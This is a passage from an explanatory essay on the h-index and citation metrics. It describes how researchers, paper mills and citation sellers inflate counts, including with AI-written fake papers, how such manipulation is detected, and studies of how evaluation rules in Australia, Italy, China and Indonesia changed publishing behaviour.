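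The index can also rank people inconsistently, as Waltman and van Eck (2011) argued in *The inconsistency of the h-index*. Suppose Ann has three papers with five citations each and Ben has four papers with four each. Ben is ahead, by 4 to 3. Each then publishes two more papers that get five citations apiece. Ann's index rises to 5 while Ben's stays at 4, so the same achievement has reversed their order. Waltman and van Eck prefer to count the papers above a fixed citation threshold, which avoids this problem. Hirsch had rejected such counts because any choice of threshold would arbitrarily favour some people.

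Still, the h-index has advantages. Anyone can recompute it from a list of papers and their citation counts, and a single lucky paper hardly affects it. If the most cited paper in the first example gained another thousand citations, the author's total would go from 30 to 1,030, but h would stay at 4. This stability matters when the paper has fifty authors. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* also reports that a flurry of early studies found the index correlated with other researchers' assessments of quality and impact.

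### Does it still track reputation?

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested whether this was still true. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and reconstructed their citation records year by year. The data from Scopus, a database that covers selected journals and conferences, included 1.3 million articles and 102 million citations. They repeated the work with Google Scholar, which indexes almost anything that looks like a paper. They used scientific honours, from Nobel Prizes to membership of national academies, as a stand-in for reputation. About a quarter of the 4,000 researchers had at least one.

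They then compared rankings by h-index with rankings by honours. Their main statistic, Kendall's τ, is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the Scopus data for physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 but had dropped to 0.00 by 2019. Across all fields and both databases, it fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

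Much of the collapse in physics has an innocent explanation. Large experiments now list every collaboration member on every paper, and all of them collect the citations. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. But Koltun and Hafner still found a strong decline when they left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, so giant collaborations can't fully explain the collapse.

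Dividing the credit among co-authors helps. Koltun and Hafner's preferred measure, h-frac, works like the h-index but divides each paper's citations by its number of authors, so a paper with 40 citations and eight authors counts as having five. Its average τ was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. It was also better at predicting who would have honours five years later.

Everyone in this elite sample had a great many citations, which makes it harder for any citation measure to separate them. The h-index may still distinguish professors from beginners, even with a τ of zero among famous physicists. Honours are also an imperfect standard, since prize committees may favour people who are already well known. Even so, the same test gave a much better result thirty years ago, when the sample was also elite. h-frac corrects only how credit is divided among coauthors, so an author can still publish any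 number of bad papers without lowering it.

Hirsch himself wrote in *Superconductivity, What the H?* (2020) that the index could "fail spectacularly and have severe unintended negative consequences". He was more concerned about orthodoxy than sloppiness. He has argued for over thirty years that the standard theory of superconductivity is wrong. This work makes up about half of his publications but has drawn less than a tenth of his citations. He suspects that referees favour papers that are likely to raise their own h-index and reject those that threaten it. He has a stake in the matter, and he concedes that his work may be neglected because he is mistaken, in which case the index didn't fail. But his suspicion about referees doesn't depend on who is right about superconductivity, because an anonymous referee can gain citations from recommending a paper and faces no penalty for a bad recommendation.

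### Citing yourself and your friends

The easiest way to raise an h-index is to cite your own papers. Much self-citation is proper, since readers need to know what a study builds on, and the normal amount varies widely by field. For the most cited authors in each field, Ioannidis and Maniadis measured the share of citations that came from the authors themselves or from their co-authors on the cited paper. One in twenty had a share above 17% in economics and business, compared with above 41% in physics and astronomy.

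Hirsch thought self-citation would distort h less than it distorts total citations, because most self-citations go to papers well above or far below the threshold. Ioannidis and Maniadis say the opposite, that h is easier to manipulate than the total. They can both be right, because Hirsch's argument holds for people who cite themselves without thinking about the index. Someone who is trying to raise it will cite the papers just below the threshold, as Hirsch also pointed out. In the first example, three well-placed citations raise h from 4 to 5, or 25%, but raise the total by only 10%.

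Authors can also form citation rings, in which people who may never have written a paper together agree to cite one another, or to cite one member who returns the favour in some other way. Paper mills can arrange for the papers they sell to cite one another, so a customer who buys a place on one paper may also receive citations from others. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. Three mills had produced more than 90% of them, and over 40% cited one another.

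Gift authorship, which means listing someone who didn't contribute enough to deserve it, increases the other quantity in the formula, the number of papers. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper a year, and each paper gains five citations a year. If they publish separately, each will have an h-index of about 8 after ten years, according to Hirsch's model. If they put all ten names on every paper, each will have ten papers a year and an h-index of about 33, although nobody has done any more work. Under h-frac, sharing authorship this way lowers each researcher's score to about 5, because each gets only a tenth of the credit for a paper.

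Nobody knows exactly how common these practices are. For *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, Fong and Wilhite (2017) sent surveys to over 110,000 scholars in eighteen disciplines and received more than 12,000 responses. They found that undeserved authorship was widespread. They also studied journal editors who pressure authors to add irrelevant citations, and authors who pad their reference lists. It's hard to say which way the low response rate, about one in nine, biases the result. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, but people who hand out undeserved authorships have good reason not to admit it.

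Publishers send databases a machine-readable list of each paper's references, and a dishonest journal can add entries that don't appear in the paper itself. These "sneaked references" inflate citation counts, as the researchers who discovered them explain in Discover Magazine's *When scientific citations go rogue*. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) reports that one researcher had gained 1,564 citations this way and one journal 826.

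### Invented authors and purchased citations

A researcher starting with no citations needs at least 400 to reach an h-index of 20. The most efficient way to get them is to write twenty documents that each cite the same twenty of the researcher's papers. These documents can be of any quality, as long as a database counts them.

Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, demonstrated this in 2010. He describes the experiment in a chapter of the book introduced by Biagioli and Lippman's *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct*. Labbé invented a researcher called Ike Antkare and used SCIgen, a program that generates grammatical nonsense, to write 100 articles, each citing all 100. Google Scholar then accepted a document only if it cited something already in the index, so he added another fake document that cited real papers and had each of the 100 articles cite it too. He put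 them all on a university web page and waited for Google to find them.

Antkare's h-index reached 94, which made him the 21st most cited scientist in a ranking based on Google Scholar, ahead of Einstein at 36th. His h-index later rose above 100, then fell to 32 and finally to zero.

Antkare didn't exist, so he had no real publications among which to hide the fake ones. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) tried the same thing with their own citation records. They copied text from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and split it into six documents credited to a fictitious author. Each document cited 129 of the group's papers. They posted the files on their university's website in April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them within a month.

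The most senior of the three went from 862 citations to 1,297, but his h-index only rose from 15 to 17. Another went from 227 citations to 416, and his h-index rose from 9 to 11. The youngest went from 4 citations and an h-index of 1 to 29 citations and an h-index of 4. This partly supports the claim that the h-index is hard to inflate, because the experimenters spread their fake citations evenly and most of them had no effect on it. It also suggests that crude manipulation helps newcomers most, who are competing for their first jobs.

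The youngest author's new h-index was also as high as it could go, because the fake documents cited only four of his papers and h can't exceed the number of papers a person has. Beyond that point, more citations don't raise h unless the person also has more papers. A careless author who publishes many papers is therefore a likely customer for someone who sells citations.

Google removed the fake author two days after the experimenters published their findings, but it didn't close the loophole. A decade later, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news and attributed them to an invented researcher at an invented university. The articles cited only each other and papers that didn't exist. The researchers couldn't open an account at arXiv, which required either an email address at a credible institution or another scientist's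 endorsement. But ResearchGate, a social network where scientists share papers, published the articles instantly, and the preprint servers Authorea and OSF published them after two days.

Google Scholar then credited the invented researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed him as the 36th most cited person on fake news. Authorea noticed and deleted the articles two weeks after publication, but Google Scholar kept counting the citations they had made.

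Ibrahim and colleagues then posed as their invented researcher and contacted a website offering an "H-index & Citations Booster". It charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. They bought 50, which arrived within 40 days in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers never mentioned any of their listed references in the text. The researchers checked everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023 and found eleven other authors who seemed to have received citations in bulk.

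For the same study, the researchers emailed over 30,000 academics at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities to ask whether they used citations when judging candidates. Most of those who replied said they did, and of these, over 60% got their figures mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied, fewer than one in fifty, so the percentages are unreliable, but the replies do show that some people at leading universities use Google Scholar in this way.

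Reese Richardson, who studies scientific fraud, has since followed the trade in citations and worked out how one company operated (Richardson, 2024). It generated nonsense papers with Mathgen, a relative of SCIgen, inserted citations to its clients' work, uploaded the papers to ResearchGate and waited for Google Scholar to index them. To show how easy this was, Richardson and the engineer Nick Wise did the same for a cat called Larry. Reason's *This Cat Gamed the Academic Publishing System* reports that twelve fake articles gave Larry an h-index of 12. Google removed the cat's citations within a week, but a year later it still had not removed the purchased citations that Richardson had exposed.

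*Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) describes a business that advertised 100 citations for $300 in a WhatsApp message Richardson saw in April 2025. An apparent client had gone from 135 citations in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Some of the new citations came from journals of the largest publishers, and many came from two fake journals with 385 different articles between them. One article was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. A paper on building foundations cited ten works of literary criticism, all by one person. Richardson concluded from the names that kept recurring in the reference lists that the business had served dozens of clients, if not hundreds.

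At the prices these two sellers asked, the 400 citations needed for an h-index of 20 would cost between $1,200 and $2,400, which is little compared with what a permanent job is worth.

### What AI has changed

People were manufacturing citations long before language models could write, but AI has made the fake documents much harder to recognise. Anyone who reads a paragraph of SCIgen can see that it is nonsense, and publishers have software to detect it. More than a hundred SCIgen papers still got into the database of IEEE, a large engineering publisher, apparently because nobody read even a paragraph of them. A language model, by contrast, can rewrite a real paper so that the result makes sense throughout.

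Somebody seems to have done this in a case from early 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, the data scientist Elle O'Brien looked up who had been citing her and found what appeared to be a reworded copy of her own preprint. The copy's six listed authors didn't exist, though three had the same university affiliations as O'Brien and her two co-authors. The text followed the original closely, but the reference list included many irrelevant papers. One conference paper it cited had 91 citations at the time, all but four from preprint servers. The owners of one server, SSRN, eventually removed fifteen fakes that cited the conference paper.

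This method needs no scientific knowledge, and because the text comes from a real study, a moderator who skims it will probably see nothing wrong. O'Brien's co-authors found the copied studies by searching for unusual technical terms that a language model is unlikely to change.

AI may also be changing what paper mills sell. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, by a journal's editor-in-chief, says that mills used to employ people with PhDs to prepare their articles and now also have AI write them. But customers can use AI too. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from an association of scholarly publishers, suggests that mills are moving into other services because some authors no longer need a ghostwriter, and that they now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. This is plausible, because a language model can write any number of papers, but getting other people's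 papers to cite them still takes some organisation.

The same article reports that one in 458 papers contained at least one fabricated reference in 2025, rising to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of these references were probably hallucinated, which is a sign of slop rather than of trading in citations. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, Google Scholar counted citations to papers that didn't exist, so a hallucinated reference that names a real researcher might occasionally raise that person's citation count by accident.

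The fake journals have also started to mislead people who have no interest in citation counts. Richardson found three cases in which Google's AI-written search summaries cited articles from the two journals he had exposed.

### How to detect it

One simple test, based on Hirsch's relation between citations and h, is to divide an author's total citations by h². Normal values are around 4, and Ioannidis and Maniadis treat a very low ratio as a sign that somebody has aimed citations at the papers that raise h. The ratio can never be less than 1, and a purely manufactured record comes very close to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues' invented researcher had 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which gives 1.05. They also found a real scientist who had received exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers in a single year. If those citations went to the same 45 papers each time, they alone would produce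 an h-index of 45, with a ratio of exactly 1.

To disguise a ratio like that by raising it to 4, the scientist would need about 6,000 more citations that didn't raise h. Buying them would cost about $18,000 at the 2025 price, but someone who generates the citing documents themselves pays almost nothing.

The test also misses clumsier manipulation. The senior author in the Spanish experiment had a normal-looking ratio both before the fake citations (3.8) and after them (4.5). The ratio rose because most of the fake citations went to papers that didn't affect his h-index.

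Ibrahim and colleagues devised the c²-index, a measure based on where an author's citations come from. It is the largest number *n* such that *n* different papers each cite the author at least *n* times. Most scientists score very low, since a paper rarely has reason to cite the same person more than a few times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% scored 12 or less. Five authors with suspicious-looking profiles scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, so the researchers multiplied the score by the share of an author's citations that come from papers citing them at least *n* times. No laureate then scored above 2. Four scientists known from public scandals all scored above 5, as did several hundred others. Four cases are too few to show how often the measure would flag an innocent person, and the researchers say a high score doesn't prove misconduct.

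Comparing databases is another option. When Ibrahim and colleagues looked up the five suspicious authors in Scopus, 96% of the citations from their peak year were missing, compared with 43% for similar authors. But the seller they dealt with claimed to place citations in 14 journals that Scopus covers. Other warning signs include references that never appear in the text, a handful of people who supply most of an author's citations, and sudden jumps from one year to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for authors whose citations had grown at least tenfold in a year. The client in Richardson's advertisement, whose citations had grown ninefold, would have fallen below that threshold.

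All of these tests detect some kind of concentration, which arises partly because fake documents used to take effort to produce. When sellers had to get each citing paper past an editor, they had reason to pack in as many clients and citations as possible. If a language model can write a thousand passable preprints, each needs to cite a client only once, and that client's c²-index will be as low as anyone's. Moderation by preprint servers would then matter more than statistics. arXiv stopped the invented author of 2023 by requiring a credible address or an endorsement, but people with real university addresses can also upload slop.

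Even a reliable test for manufactured citations wouldn't identify who had ordered them. In the case that O'Brien uncovered, the two researchers who gained the most citations both denied any involvement and asked SSRN to take fake papers down. They may be telling the truth, because anyone can plant citations to a colleague's work to make the colleague look like a cheat. This makes *a*, the chance in the deterrence condition that blame reaches the right person, small, and it makes the chance of blaming a bystander worryingly large. A database can avoid the problem by deleting the citations without accusing anybody. PhilPapers, a philosophy index that had listed the two fake journals, removed all their articles within days of Richardson's report. But deletion only removes the benefit of the citations, so a guilty client who escapes blame loses no more than the fee.

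## How do researchers behave when counts of papers and citations decide careers?

People pay for citations because committees count them, but scientists were counting publications long before the h-index. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of counting them to the mathematician Charles Babbage, who complained in 1830 that the Royal Society of London awarded its medals subjectively. He suggested that its journal publish a yearly count of each member's papers and that the Society sort its members into classes by that count. At the time, candidates for elected positions in the Society mostly described their contributions to knowledge in prose. By the middle of the century, nearly all submitted lists of publications instead. A catalogue of scientific papers that first appeared in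 1867 was meant to help readers find existing work, but people soon used it to count each author's papers.

Counting became more tempting after the Second World War, when universities grew so much that committee members could no longer know most candidates or journals firsthand. Britain had about 4,000 academics before the war and 200,000 in 2015. The number of journals worldwide rose from about 10,000 in 1950 to 62,000 in 1980. In 1964 Eugene Garfield, an American information scientist, launched the Science Citation Index, which let readers look up a paper and find the later papers that cited it. It was a search tool, but it also made citations easy to count. Garfield also devised the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. Committees came to use this measure of journals to judge the people who published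 in them.

Governments then began tying money to research performance. Britain held its first national research assessment in 1986. According to *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015), the original aim was to decide how to divide public funds, and people only later justified the assessments as a way to improve research too. University rankings added a reason to raise a whole institution's numbers. In *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, Baccini and Petrovich (2023) describe a Russian programme that aimed to get at least five universities into the world's top hundred. Its council monitored publication and citation counts. Malaysia wanted a larger share of its academics to have at least 100 citations each. Russia and Romania also paid researchers for individual papers.

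### Why committees rely on counts

Babbage wanted counts because he distrusted personal judgement, and Italy's recent history suggests that he had a point. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) describes decades of complaints that professors rigged the national competitions for academic posts in favour of their protégés. Governments kept changing the procedures, with modest success. A 2010 law therefore required national accreditation for anyone becoming an associate or full professor. Candidates in the sciences had to pass numerical thresholds, which made it harder for a powerful professor to promote someone who had published almost nothing.

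Reading everyone's work would also have taken a great deal of time. The first call for accreditation, in 2012, drew 59,148 applications for 184 committees, or about 320 each. At five papers per applicant, each committee would have had to read about 1,600. Careful reading isn't neutral either, since referees judged the same paper far more kindly when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. Even The Cairo Review's *The Arithmetic of Prestige*, an essay very hostile to metrics, concedes that numbers can "discipline patronage".

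A committee still chose among the people who passed the thresholds, so a patron's favourite needed only to reach the required numbers. The patron's friends could help by citing the favourite's papers.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. He was writing about attempts to steer the British economy through the money supply. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing the auditing of British universities. *Publication games* explains that this happens because people who want a higher number can often change it directly, without changing the activity it stands for.

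Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a stronger claim in 1976. The more a number is used to make decisions in a society, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law is that the number becomes less informative, and Campbell added that the work itself gets worse.

*Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) mentions a case that fits the first law better than the second. Britain's National Health Service paid family doctors for better care of patients with diabetes and asthma, and the recorded quality of care went up. The main effect may have been that doctors kept better records. If so, the measure became less reliable without making anyone's treatment worse.

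Neither law predicts how large the effect will be, and a target sometimes works as intended. We can judge a target's effect more easily if we compare people's behaviour before and after a rule changed, and preferably also compare them with people the rule didn't affect.

### Did Australia buy more papers and worse ones?

The classic case is Australia, where the federal government had divided some of its research money among universities according to their research income and postgraduate numbers. Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* reports that the government added publications to the formula in 1995. A peer-reviewed paper counted regardless of quality. In *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, the bibliometrician Linda Butler explains that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned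 it.

Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index had grown by 25% in a decade, while its papers had lost ground in citations. Among 11 developed countries ranked by citation impact, Australia fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept growing. Butler considered changes in the database and other explanations, and compared two universities that had managed research differently since the late 1980s. She concluded that the main cause was a culture of evaluation that rewarded raw counts.

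Australia had reached tenth place two years before the formula changed, which doesn't fit a simple version of this story. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with a longer series and came to the opposite conclusion, that Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after the change. They also found little support for Butler's claim when they tried to reconstruct her data.

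According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, Butler replied that universities knew the policy was coming and responded before the government formally introduced it. She added that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, but that their output in low-impact journals had grown faster. Her point about timing is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test because there is no longer a clear date when behaviour should have changed.

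The two sides may also have measured different things. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) found that regions with more publications tended to have more citations per paper after adjusting for field, but that measures of journal prestige could show the opposite. Australians might have published many extra papers in less prestigious journals and still have attracted more citations per paper than before.

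Norway later adopted a formula that paid more for publications in better outlets. *Science of science* (2022) describes a comparison of Norway and Australia in which Norway's citation impact did not fall. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* disputes that the comparison shows any advantage for the Norwegian model. Everyone in the debate over Australia accepts that its share of papers grew. Whether the average paper got worse is still unsettled, and nobody measured how carefully authors had checked their work.

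Purnell's own case, Indonesia, gives clearer evidence that researchers choose the quickest way to score. From 2012 onwards, government guidelines encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, but didn't distinguish between journal articles and conference papers, which are usually quicker and easier to publish. The share of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far above the global norm. No other country in South East Asia showed the same pattern, and a growing share of the conferences took place in Indonesia itself. Purnell checked several databases, in case one of them had added many Indonesian conferences. Other explanations remain possible, such as government grants for attending conferences, but the shift to conference papers fits the promotion rules well.

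### Italian professors cite themselves more

The Italian accreditation rules gave researchers a reason to collect citations from any source. To qualify in the sciences, a candidate normally had to pass two of three thresholds, for articles, citations and the h-index. In the first round, each threshold was the median among people who already held the post, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two measures. Citations from the candidate's own papers counted. The evaluation agency recalculates the thresholds for every round, so if everyone raises their numbers, later candidates may have to raise theirs further.

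Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response at the level of the whole country. They defined a country's "inwardness" as the percentage of its citations that come from the country itself. This includes self-citations and citations that compatriots exchange as favours, along with all the legitimate ones. Large countries naturally cite themselves more, so a high level does not prove gaming. They therefore looked for sudden changes, comparing Italy with ten other rich countries.

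From 2000 to 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, close to the group's average of 1.2. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, about twice the average of 4.0. Germany had the second-largest rise, at 5.5 points. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

Italy's rate of international collaboration remained among the lowest in Europe and didn't jump, so a boom in collaboration doesn't seem to explain the change. Such a boom would have been an innocent explanation, because Baccini and colleagues' method also counts citations from a foreign co-author's country. They couldn't directly rule out that Italian researchers had moved into narrower topics, where there are fewer other people to cite, but they thought it unlikely that researchers in most fields had done so at the same moment, and only in Italy.

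Two problems weaken the result. Abramo and colleagues point out that the citation thresholds applied only to the sciences, yet the study also covered the social sciences and humanities. Inwardness rose unusually fast in those fields too, which the accreditation rules alone don't explain, although Italy's separate national research assessment also relied heavily on citations. The second problem is that authors tend to cite their own papers sooner than other people do, and the study gave recent papers less time to collect citations. Baccini and Petrovich acknowledged that this exaggerated the increase in later years. But it did so for every country, so it can't easily explain why Italy diverged from the rest.

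When Baccini and Petrovich corrected this for 50 countries, they found that self-citation had fallen in most of them. Twelve countries had unusual trends, including Russia, Indonesia, Romania and Malaysia. Italy was the only one of the original eleven rich countries among them. Baccini and Petrovich then reviewed the research policies of the twelve and found incentives for publications or citations in all of them. This suggests a link, but a proper test would also have to check how many of the other 38 countries had similar policies.

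Abramo and colleagues provide better evidence because they followed individuals. They counted how often each of 15,037 science professors cited their own earlier papers in 2008–2012 and in 2013–2017. The average rose from 1.74 to 2.00 self-citations per paper. Part of the rise was innocent, since older researchers have more papers of their own to cite. After adjusting for this, the number of co-authors, foreign collaborators and how specialised each professor was, they estimated an increase of 9.5%, or roughly one extra self-citation in every six papers.

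The study had no comparison group outside Italy, so a worldwide trend could account for some of the increase in self-citation. But the increase varied with how much a professor stood to gain from accreditation, as one would expect if the rules caused it. It appeared in all disciplines and ranks, with very few extreme cases. Abramo and colleagues also warn that the increase isn't necessarily gaming, because people who know that citations matter may become more scrupulous about crediting their own relevant work.

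Most likely, then, a great many ordinary professors each made a small adjustment within a few years. Adding a self-citation is much less serious than writing a careless paper. Still, if career rules can alter something as minor as a reference list, they can probably also affect how much time researchers spend on checks that no committee will see.

### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities paid researchers directly for papers. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu examined 168 policy documents from 100 of these universities and reported in 2017 that a single paper in an internationally indexed journal earned between $30 and $165,000. The largest sums were for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Such payments add to *G* in the deterrence condition.

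In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying cash rewards for papers, to rely less on counts of indexed papers in hiring and promotion, and to judge people on a small number of representative works. The effect is hard to isolate because the pandemic began in the same weeks and disrupted research everywhere. A ban on bonuses also doesn't remove the value of a long publication list to someone who wants a job.

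The Chinese citation data also contrast with Italy's. Baccini and Petrovich found that the share of self-citations in China fell by 22 percentage points between 1996 and 2018. Chinese universities mostly paid for publishing in listed journals, and citing oneself doesn't help with that. Researchers who respond to rewards would therefore behave differently in the two countries.

### What millions of papers can and cannot prove

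Fire and Guestrin looked for Goodhart's law across science as a whole, using a database of more than 120 million papers published up to 2014. For much of the analysis they kept only the papers with a permanent identifier and at least five references, about 22 million, because the full database included many news items and letters.

*Goodhart's Law*, Fire's summary for a general audience, lists the main trends. Papers became shorter, while author lists, titles and abstracts became longer. Researchers cited themselves more and published more papers early in their careers. Five years after publication, 72% of all the papers, and 25% of those with at least five references, had no citations. Fire and Guestrin conclude that paper counts, citation counts and the h-index have become targets and no longer measure importance well.

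The gap between 72% and 25% shows how heavily the answer depends on what counts as a paper, which is a reason to be cautious with data of this kind. Fire and Guestrin also found that 45.5% of the papers in *Nature* in 1999 had at least one author who had published there before, and that this had risen to over 76% by 2014. They suspect that overwhelmed editors were playing safe, but longer author lists would produce a similar increase even if nobody's motives had changed. If each author has a 14% chance of having published in *Nature* before, the chance that a paper has at least one such author is 45% with four authors and 78% with ten.

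*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) covers 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. Author lists grew in all 23 fields. In computer science, the average rose from 2.6 authors per paper to 4.6. The number of papers per author also rose until about 2020, but when credit for each paper was divided equally among its authors, output per person fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. For example, two people who each used to write two papers alone might now write three together. Each then has three papers on their CV instead of two, but together they have produced three instead of four.

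Cunningham and colleagues suggest that gift authorship may be part of the reason, because an author who contributes nothing still takes a share of the credit in this calculation. They also list legitimate causes, such as larger research groups, work that spans several disciplines, and the time it takes to coordinate a team. Interdisciplinary work can't be the whole explanation, since author lists also grew in single-subject journals. A sharper fall in output per person after 2020 is partly an artefact, because recent papers take time to appear in the database.

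They also counted promotional words such as "novel" and "innovative" in the abstracts. These words had been getting more common since 2000, and the increase sped up in 2023, as did the rise in words typical of language models. The papers with the most AI-typical vocabulary had about 30% more promotional words than those with the least. The AI list itself includes promotional-sounding words such as "groundbreaking" and "showcases", so part of this result may only reflect a style that scores highly on both measures.

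None of these trends shows that metrics were responsible. Over the same decades, research budgets grew, email made distant collaboration easy, and databases began to cover more journals. All of these could lead to more papers with more authors even without metrics. The studies of Italy cover far fewer papers but are more persuasive, because they can show whether behaviour changed when the rules did, and whether it changed most among the people with the most to gain.

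### How rigour can fall when nobody cheats

So far we have assumed that people respond deliberately to rewards, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed in *The natural selection of bad science* that standards can fall even if they don't. Their argument borrows from evolution. Laboratories differ in how they work, those that publish more train more of the next generation, and students tend to work the way their supervisors did. The habits that produce the most papers therefore spread, whether or not anyone adopted them for that reason.

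Their computer model contains 100 laboratories, all honest. Each has an effort level between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its methods. Effort takes time, so a careful laboratory starts fewer studies. Each study tests a hypothesis, and one hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories detect a true hypothesis 80% of the time. The chance of a positive result for a false hypothesis is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2*e*), where *e* is the laboratory's effort. Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

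The formulas imply the following for three laboratories that test only new hypotheses:

| Effort | Studies started in 100 rounds | Chance that a false hypothesis looks true | Papers published | Share of those papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort to a fifth publishes two and a half times as many papers, mainly because it gets more false positives. Its researchers may not realize this, because to them the laboratory seems good at choosing hypotheses.

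At the end of each round, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with slight random changes. All the simulations started with careful laboratories, at an effort of 75. Over a million rounds, average effort sank to nearly the minimum and most published findings became false.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies. If a finding failed to hold up, the laboratory that had published it lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Effort still fell to its minimum, though it fell more slowly when they required half of all studies to be repetitions.

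This weakens the case for lasting accountability, because a penalty of 100 times the gain is far harsher than any in the earlier examples. Part of the reason is that careful laboratories incur the penalty too, which reduces the reward for care. Under the model's formulas, a careful laboratory that repeats published work fails to confirm about 47% of another careful laboratory's findings and 72% of those from the laboratory with an effort of 15.

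The other reason is that only top performers get copied, so the average hardly matters. With enough checking, careful laboratories do better on average, but the very top performers are still careless ones that happened to escape exposure. Suppose five of ten candidates for a job are careless, and each of those five has a 70% chance of having been exposed already. Those who escaped have the longest publication lists. The chance that at least one of the five escaped is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, so a committee that picks the longest unblemished list will usually hire a careless person, even though each careless candidate was more likely to be exposed than to escape.

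The deterrence condition does not cover this because it describes a deliberate choice. Even if a penalty is large enough to deter anyone who considers it, the profession can still fill up with people who took the risk without thinking and were lucky.

Smaldino and McElreath kept their model deliberately simple and didn't explore the full range of possible settings. They expect its conclusion to hold as long as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort allows more output. But the laboratories in the model never learn from seeing a rival punished, whereas Italian professors apparently adjusted to new rules within a few years. The model also penalizes any result that fails to hold up. A penalty only for clear signs of carelessness, such as hallucinated references, would rarely hurt careful researchers and so ought to work better.

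Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Power to detect the small effects common in social science averaged only 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, although methodologists had been urging researchers to use larger samples since 1962. This fits the model, but the expense of large samples would be enough to explain it. They also cite a study of hiring in one field of biology at France's national research organisation. New recruits had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013, so competition for posts there did come to favour longer publication lists, or at least lists with more co-authored papers.

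AI should strengthen this kind of selection. In the model, a laboratory that gives up all effort starts only 1.6 times as many studies as a careful one. By the earlier estimate based on Tao's example, someone using AI could produce about twenty careless papers in the time one careful paper takes. Habits can also spread much faster than the model assumes, because a researcher can copy a colleague's AI workflow in an afternoon without waiting for a new generation of laboratories.

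### Shame and normal practice

In SPSP's *Bad science evolves*, Smaldino separates deliberate fraud from methods that spread because they get published. The difference matters for any remedy that relies on reputation. Fraudsters know they have something to hide and can worry about exposure. Researchers who learned from a successful supervisor to let a language model write the literature review, references included, have no such worry. When they estimate the risk of publishing, *L* looks like zero to them because they don't believe they have done anything their colleagues would hold against them. They may even be right, if most of their colleagues work the same way.

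The threat of a damaged reputation should therefore work best while a practice is still disreputable, and there is some evidence that many bad habits haven't become fully respectable. In Fong and Wilhite's survey, as Fire and Guestrin summarise it, most researchers disapproved of manipulating authorship and citations, but many felt pressured to take part, and some said that this was simply how people play the game. Those who disapprove but go along could still feel shame. A credible penalty might give them a reason to refuse, though it would do less to deter those who see nothing wrong.

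Norms for using AI are still forming. Many of the extra papers in mathematics come from people who hadn't been submitting in the field before, and some may never have had a supervisor to teach them how to check a paper. Clear rules, such as a requirement to open every reference, would at least tell these authors what others expect. Punishing them years later for breaking an expectation they had never heard of would come too late to change how they wrote their papers.

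## Do researchers pay a lasting price when bad work is traced to them?

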